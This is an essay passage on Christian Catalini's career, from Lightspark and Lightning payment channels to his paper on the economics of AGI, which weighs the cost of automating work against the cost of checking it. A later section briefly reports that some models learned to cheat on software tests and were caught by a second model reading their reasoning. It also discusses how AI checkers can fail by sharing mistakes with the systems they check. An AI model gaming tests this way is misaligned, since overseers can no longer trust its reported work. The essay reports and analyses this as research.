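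Catalini's explanation fits what happened in October 2019, when regulators and politicians could press each payment company separately. It also matches what he told Unchained at the time, that a properly designed association would have no single point of failure and could survive any member's departure, including Facebook's. But openness only helps a network survive pressure and doesn't make people use it, as the MIT experiment had shown. By 2025 Catalini also had a commercial reason to favour open networks, because he had co-founded a company that builds on one.

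### Lightspark and the Lightning Network

Marcus and Catalini launched that company, Lightspark, in May 2022. Their co-founders included Kevin Hurley, another of the 53 people listed on the Libra technical paper, and Jai Massari, a financial lawyer. The Cato Institute's page *Jai Massari* describes the business as building core infrastructure on the Lightning Network, a system for making bitcoin payments without recording each one on bitcoin's main ledger.

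Suppose Ben, who bought Ana's guitar in the earlier example, now wants weekly lessons from her at $20 each. He locks $100 of bitcoin in a payment channel, an entry on the main ledger that neither of them can spend alone. After the first lesson, they both sign an agreement that gives Ben $80 and Ana $20. After the second, they sign a new one that gives Ben $60 and Ana $40. They keep these agreements private and publish only the last one when they close the channel. The main ledger records only the opening and the closing, however many lessons Ben takes.

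Ben could try to cheat by publishing the first agreement, which gives him more. Ana would then have a fixed period to prove that it was out of date and claim the whole $100. She has to watch the ledger or pay someone to watch it for her.

Most people don't have a channel with everyone they want to pay, so the network passes payments along. If Ben wants to pay Ana and both have a channel with Carla, Ana creates a secret number and sends Ben a scrambled version of it. Ben promises to pay Carla if she can produce the number, and Carla makes the same promise to Ana. Carla can get the number only by paying Ana, and she then uses it to collect that amount plus a small fee from Ben.

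But one side of a channel can run out of money. After five lessons Ben has nothing left on his side, while Ana has $100 on hers. A company handling thousands of payments must keep enough bitcoin in the right channels and keep its computers online. Lightspark sold businesses a service that did this for them, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began using it in 2024.

Lightning is one way to address the speed problem that had led Libra's team to choose a permissioned network. But it carries bitcoin, whose price moves much more than a basket of currencies would. Anyone who wants to send dollars and have them arrive as dollars needs them converted to bitcoin and back.

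An archived company page from 2024 lists Catalini as Lightspark's chief strategy officer. During that period, he often wrote publicly about stablecoins and competition. In June 2024, for example, he and Massari published an article on whether the stablecoin market would have a single winner. Two months earlier, he had argued in *Forbes* that governments should regulate in ways that let technology companies disrupt themselves, instead of relying on antitrust law.

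It is unclear when or why he left, and MIT Sloan gives no date or reason. Stackforce still listed him as chief strategy officer in May 2026, but a month later The Org's *Lightspark*, a chart of the company's staff, listed him as a co-founder and adviser to the chief executive. He may have moved to an advisory role before leaving, but either page could be out of date.

Catalini also served on the Technology Advisory Committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, from March 2023 to March 2025, according to Stackforce. The Org lists him, without dates, on the advisory board of the Coinbase Institute, the exchange's policy research arm. FF News lists him as a strategic adviser to Chainlink Labs, which develops software for bringing outside data onto blockchains. That profile was probably written between July 2021 and early 2022, since it calls him both a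 research scientist at MIT and Diem's chief economist. In September 2025 he became an adviser to Skyfire, a start-up that builds payment systems for AI agents.

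## From digital money to the economics of AI

Catalini came to AI through crypto, starting a four-part *Forbes* series on the intersection of the two in November 2024. In the first essay, he asked whether crypto could decentralize AI's computing power, data or business models and concluded, according to the summary on MIT's blockchain website, that the hype was ahead of the reality. In the second, published that December, he asked whether crypto's built-in scarcity could counter AI's abundance.

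He then turned to the wider question of which work AI would take over. In *What Gets Measured, AI Will Automate*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*, Catalini, Wu and Zhang (2025) argued that AI would take over any work people could measure, including creative and professional work. "If you can shoehorn a phenomenon into numbers, AI will learn it," they wrote. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, picked out the passage as describing the central problem for management in the age of AI.

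In *AI just gave you superpowers*, an interview hosted by the venture capital firm a16z crypto, Catalini described a "semi-existential crisis" over the speed of AI progress and what was still worth people's time. He wanted to take the measurement idea to its limit, and he was tired of hearing that machines would never have taste or judgment. He called that claim "cope" because nobody could define either word and good engineers already needed to supply less judgment than a few months earlier. He wrote the resulting paper with Hui, Wu and four chatbots, which he called great co-authors even though they kept deleting passages the team needed.

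### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in the economy:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show / expert's experience

The cost to automate falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on human experts, who take years to train and have limited time, and on how long a mistake stays hidden. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad start-up investment may take years to show up, and someone has to be responsible for it in the meantime.

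A company automates a task when an AI agent costs less than a person, and checks the result when the check fits its budget. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. This can hide some of the danger. If agents can do five tasks out of ten and people can afford to check five, the gap is zero, but if only two tasks are on both lists, agents will do three tasks unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the risk comes from those unchecked tasks. They sort work into four zones:

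| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes |
| Pure Tacit | No | No |

They argue that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because people can check the results in seconds. As computing gets cheaper, more work moves into the top two zones. If expertise also declines, more of that work becomes Runaway Risk.

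At a hypothetical law firm, a junior lawyer drafts a contract in eight hours at $100 an hour, and a senior lawyer checks it in two hours at $200 an hour. The contract costs $1,200, a third of it for checking. The senior lawyers have 200 hours a month for checking, enough for 100 contracts. Then an AI agent starts drafting contracts for $2 each. A checked contract now costs $402, nearly all of it for checking. The firm can now produce 1,000 drafts a month, but its senior lawyers can still check only 100.

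Suppose 4% of the drafts have a serious flaw, which a check would always catch. If the firm sends out all 1,000, the number of flawed contracts that reach clients is

share flawed × share unchecked × total = 0.04 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 36 a month

This has the same form as the paper's equation for what Catalini and colleagues call the "Trojan Horse" externality, in which work that looks sound harms largely people who had no say in the decision.

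Suppose each flaw costs $15,000. The expected loss on an unchecked contract is $600, so a $400 check is worth the money. But if the clients bear three-quarters of the loss, skipping the check costs the firm only $150. The firm saves $250 per contract by not checking, while the firm and its clients together lose $200. The firm would check only if it bore at least two-thirds of the loss. Competition makes this worse, since a rival that skips checks can charge less.

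If this happens across the economy, Catalini and colleagues expect a "hollow economy", in which measured output soars while people get less of what they wanted and lose control of the systems producing it. The alternative is an "augmented economy", in which better tools and training let checking keep up.

### Losing the people who can check

The junior lawyer's eight hours also served as training. Without that work, the firm will eventually run short of senior lawyers, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the missing junior loop. In the simpler version of their model, expertise builds up through work and practice and fades at a steady rate, so in the long run

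experience = (time working + time practising) / rate of loss

If people spend half their time on such work, do no separate practice and lose 10% of their experience a year, their experience settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If AI cuts that work to a tenth of their time, it settles at 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. The cost to verify is inversely proportional to experience, so the same check costs five times as much.

That result assumes wages stay the same. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise faster than their experience, so more experience makes a check more expensive. Losing experience would then make checking cheaper, which contradicts the missing junior loop. The two results are compatible if one describes an individual expert and the other describes the economy's whole supply of experts, but the model uses one variable for both.

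Senior experts have a different problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. When a senior lawyer corrects a draft, the correction can become training data for the next system. Refusing to help does little good, because another lawyer with similar experience will probably accept the fee. Catalini told a16z crypto that AI labs already hire leading finance experts to write the tests and training material that will eventually displace their peers.

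As a remedy, Catalini and colleagues propose practice in simulators, much as pilots train. They concede that if a simulator can reproduce a task perfectly, AI can automate that task. Simulators can therefore bring people to the edge of current knowledge but not past it. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini advised young people to use every AI tool they could find, build something they cared about, see what was wrong with it and try again.

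### Evidence and rival views

Catalini and colleagues support parts of their argument with other people's findings instead of estimating their model from data. The most relevant finding comes from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to less exposed ones. The declines were concentrated where AI mostly replaced work rather than assisting with it. That fits the first step of the missing junior loop, but a shortage of experts would take years to appear. The paper also cites a correlation Google found between software teams' use of AI and less stable releases.

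Other economists see the main constraint elsewhere. Ajay Agrawal, Catalini's doctoral supervisor, and Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, his co-authors on blockchain and crowdfunding respectively, treat AI as a tool that makes human judgment more valuable and full automation less likely. Catalini and colleagues reply that agents will acquire much of that judgment, and that someone who can judge one agent's work still can't keep up with a hundred. In Pascual Restrepo's model, by contrast, once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, the economy can grow with computing power and living standards can rise without human effort. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.7% to productivity over ten years, partly because hard tasks often lack a clear measure of success for AI to learn from. All three accounts predate the paper, so none is a response to it.

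Early readers of the paper from outside economics were mostly friendly. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, called it a "fun paper" that took the prospect of a machine-run economy seriously in his newsletter, *Import AI 447*. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, Wu (2026) presented the argument at a California state senator's town hall in July 2026. Farsight's interviewer praised the paper's clarity about AI's problems but suggested that it relied too heavily on software work. Catalini answered that software comes first because programmers get fast feedback, and that legal, financial and medical work will follow.

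### Does checking have to stay slow?

Mathematics is the clearest case where it doesn't. People or AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of the reasoning. A mathematician still has to confirm that the code states the right theorem.

Catalini and colleagues allow for this. They list mathematical proofs and protein folding under "easy verification", where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. But they also reclassify any check that becomes measurable, such as an automated software test, as execution. Only checks that nobody has automated still count as the scarce human kind, so the claim that human checking stays scarce is partly true by definition. The paper doesn't estimate how much work will remain in that category, which is what matters in practice.

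Catalini told Farsight that for many complete tasks "the model can do the work" and checking is the last bottleneck. He made an exception for frontier research, where AI has no established answers to learn from and progress depends on thinking of the right experiment, so coming up with a good idea is also a bottleneck.

Doing and checking can also be hard to separate in software. Eddy Lazzarin, the investment firm's chief technology officer for crypto, said in the a16z crypto interview that agents' work was often flawed in subtle ways, and that guiding and correcting it had become a huge part of an engineer's job. He counted all of this as verification, although some of it involves completing work that the agent did badly.

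Catalini applied the idea of a verification bottleneck to AI research in a June 2026 essay, *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*. He wrote that AI systems were already improving AI, and that the gains would compound until they were limited by verification.

An obvious solution is to have AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to try it, because the cost falls with the price of computing. Their objection is that two systems with similar designs and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. If one invents a plausible falsehood, the other may accept it, and the company will think the work is safe. In the model, alignment, the degree to which agents do what people intend, settles at

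oversight / (oversight + drift rate × measurability gap)

With invented values of 0.5 for oversight, 1 for the drift rate and 0.5 for the gap, alignment is 50%. If shared mistakes multiply the drift rate by 10 and the true gap stays the same, alignment falls to 9%. Catalini and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that the multiplier is large. It would be smaller if the checker were a very different system from the one it checks.

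One of the paper's own examples suggests that AI checkers can still be useful. Some models had learned to cheat on software tests, and researchers caught them by using a second model to read their reasoning. Catalini has since softened the point, telling a16z crypto that "in many cases, AI will verify AI" before the work reaches a person at the end of the chain.

### What a ledger can check

Catalini's blockchain research was also about the cost of verification, but the computers on a blockchain network check a ledger against fixed rules, so they all get the same answer. A senior lawyer checking a contract has to decide whether it does what the client needs, which the client may never have fully explained.

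In the paper, Catalini and colleagues cite the blockchain paper's finding that cryptography can make it much cheaper to verify where digital information came from, and they apply it to AI. Signed records could show which model produced a piece of work, what data it used and who approved it. They expect buyers to pay more for work with such proof, and "human-made" to become a valuable label as machine-made work becomes abundant.

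This would help with only part of the problem. A signed record could prove that the senior lawyer approved the contract, but not that she read it carefully or that it protects the client. Catalini and colleagues argue that cheaper proof of origin will move some tasks from Runaway Risk to Safe Industrial. That holds when origin is the main uncertainty, or when good records make mistakes easier to trace. But when judging the work is the expensive part, as in the law firm, most of the cost remains.

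They also call cryptocurrencies and related systems the easiest way to make proof of origin machine-readable and transferable between companies. They expect agents to pay each other in stablecoins, over networks that carry these records with the money. This is a narrower role for crypto than decentralizing AI, an idea Catalini had doubted in 2024. In interviews, his evidence for the narrower role includes a start-up founder's report that an agent behaved more reliably after switching to stablecoin payments, because it had more information about what was happening. Catalini has advised crypto companies, including one that builds payment systems for agents, so he may benefit if businesses follow this advice.

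### Liability without gatekeepers

The paper's main policy proposal would change the law firm's calculation by having companies carry insurance or hold capital in proportion to the harm their agents could do, once the agents pass a set level of autonomy. Insurers can't price a risk they know nothing about, so governments would first have to require standard incident reports and records of what agents did. Governments would also pay for shared databases of failures, independent testing and training simulators, since no company gains enough from these to fund them properly. Catalini returned to liability in *The Korea Herald* in June 2026, drawing lessons from 17th-century sea trade for AI agents that buy and sell on people's behalf.

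Catalini doesn't want governments to slow AI down or decide who may use it. He told MIT Sloan that a rule limiting AI to assisting human workers would probably not survive competitive pressure. In his June 2026 essay *Intelligence wants to be free*, he attacked government approval of AI models. Without clear and technically sound guidelines, he wrote, approval becomes a way to pick winners and keep out newcomers, and it gives AI labs someone to blame if a model goes wrong. He compared the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI to what regulators had done to Libra's "naive ideas for decentralization".

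The comparison between Libra and AI is most useful as a warning about concentration. Catalini had concluded that Libra was vulnerable because officials could put pressure on a single architect, and the few leading AI labs are similarly exposed. The comparison gives less support to the argument that officials are wrong to intervene. They worried that Libra would undermine national currencies or suffer a run, whereas the case for controlling AI is based on other dangers, including some that Catalini's own paper describes.

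His two positions are compatible up to a point. Under a liability rule, anyone can release a model as long as they pay for the harm it does, while an approval rule lets an official block the release. But mandatory insurance can also keep out start-ups that can't find an insurer, and capital requirements are easier for large companies to meet. The paper also proposes that democracies use border measures against "uncertified agentic services", which would require someone to decide what counts as certified.

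When Farsight suggested that this sounded like European technology policy, Catalini said he would argue the opposite. He thinks detailed rules will be out of date before they take effect and general ones won't prevent the failures people worry about. His four priorities were retraining, support for open-source models, public data on failures and outcomes, and better conditions for start-ups. The first three are also in the paper, but his list left out the paper's proposals for certification and compulsory insurance. His objection to detailed rules applies to those too, since someone would have to keep the autonomy thresholds and reporting standards up to date.

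Liability is also least useful for the worst harms. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and Catalini and colleagues admit that private insurers may be unable to cover systems close to AGI. This is the best argument for checking some models before release, and Catalini doesn't answer it in his essay. He does leave some room for approval under clear technical standards, because he objects to approval without them.

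Open-source models make liability harder to assign, since a developer has little control over how others use a model once it is public. Catalini and colleagues accept that open release may make rare, severe misuse more likely. They think it will still reduce harm on average, because many more people can look for flaws, but they call the overall balance an empirical question.

Catalini doesn't expect that, if governments leave the market alone, the leading labs will take over the economy. In the August 2026 essay *No, Anthropic Won’t Be the Only Company Left*, he compared AI to steam, electricity and the railroads. He argued that such technologies enrich the businesses that complement them more than the companies that create them. One of AI's complements is verifying its work, and the 2026 paper predicts concentration in that business. High-stakes verification may end up with a few firms that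 have both the best experts and enough money to cover the losses when an agent fails.
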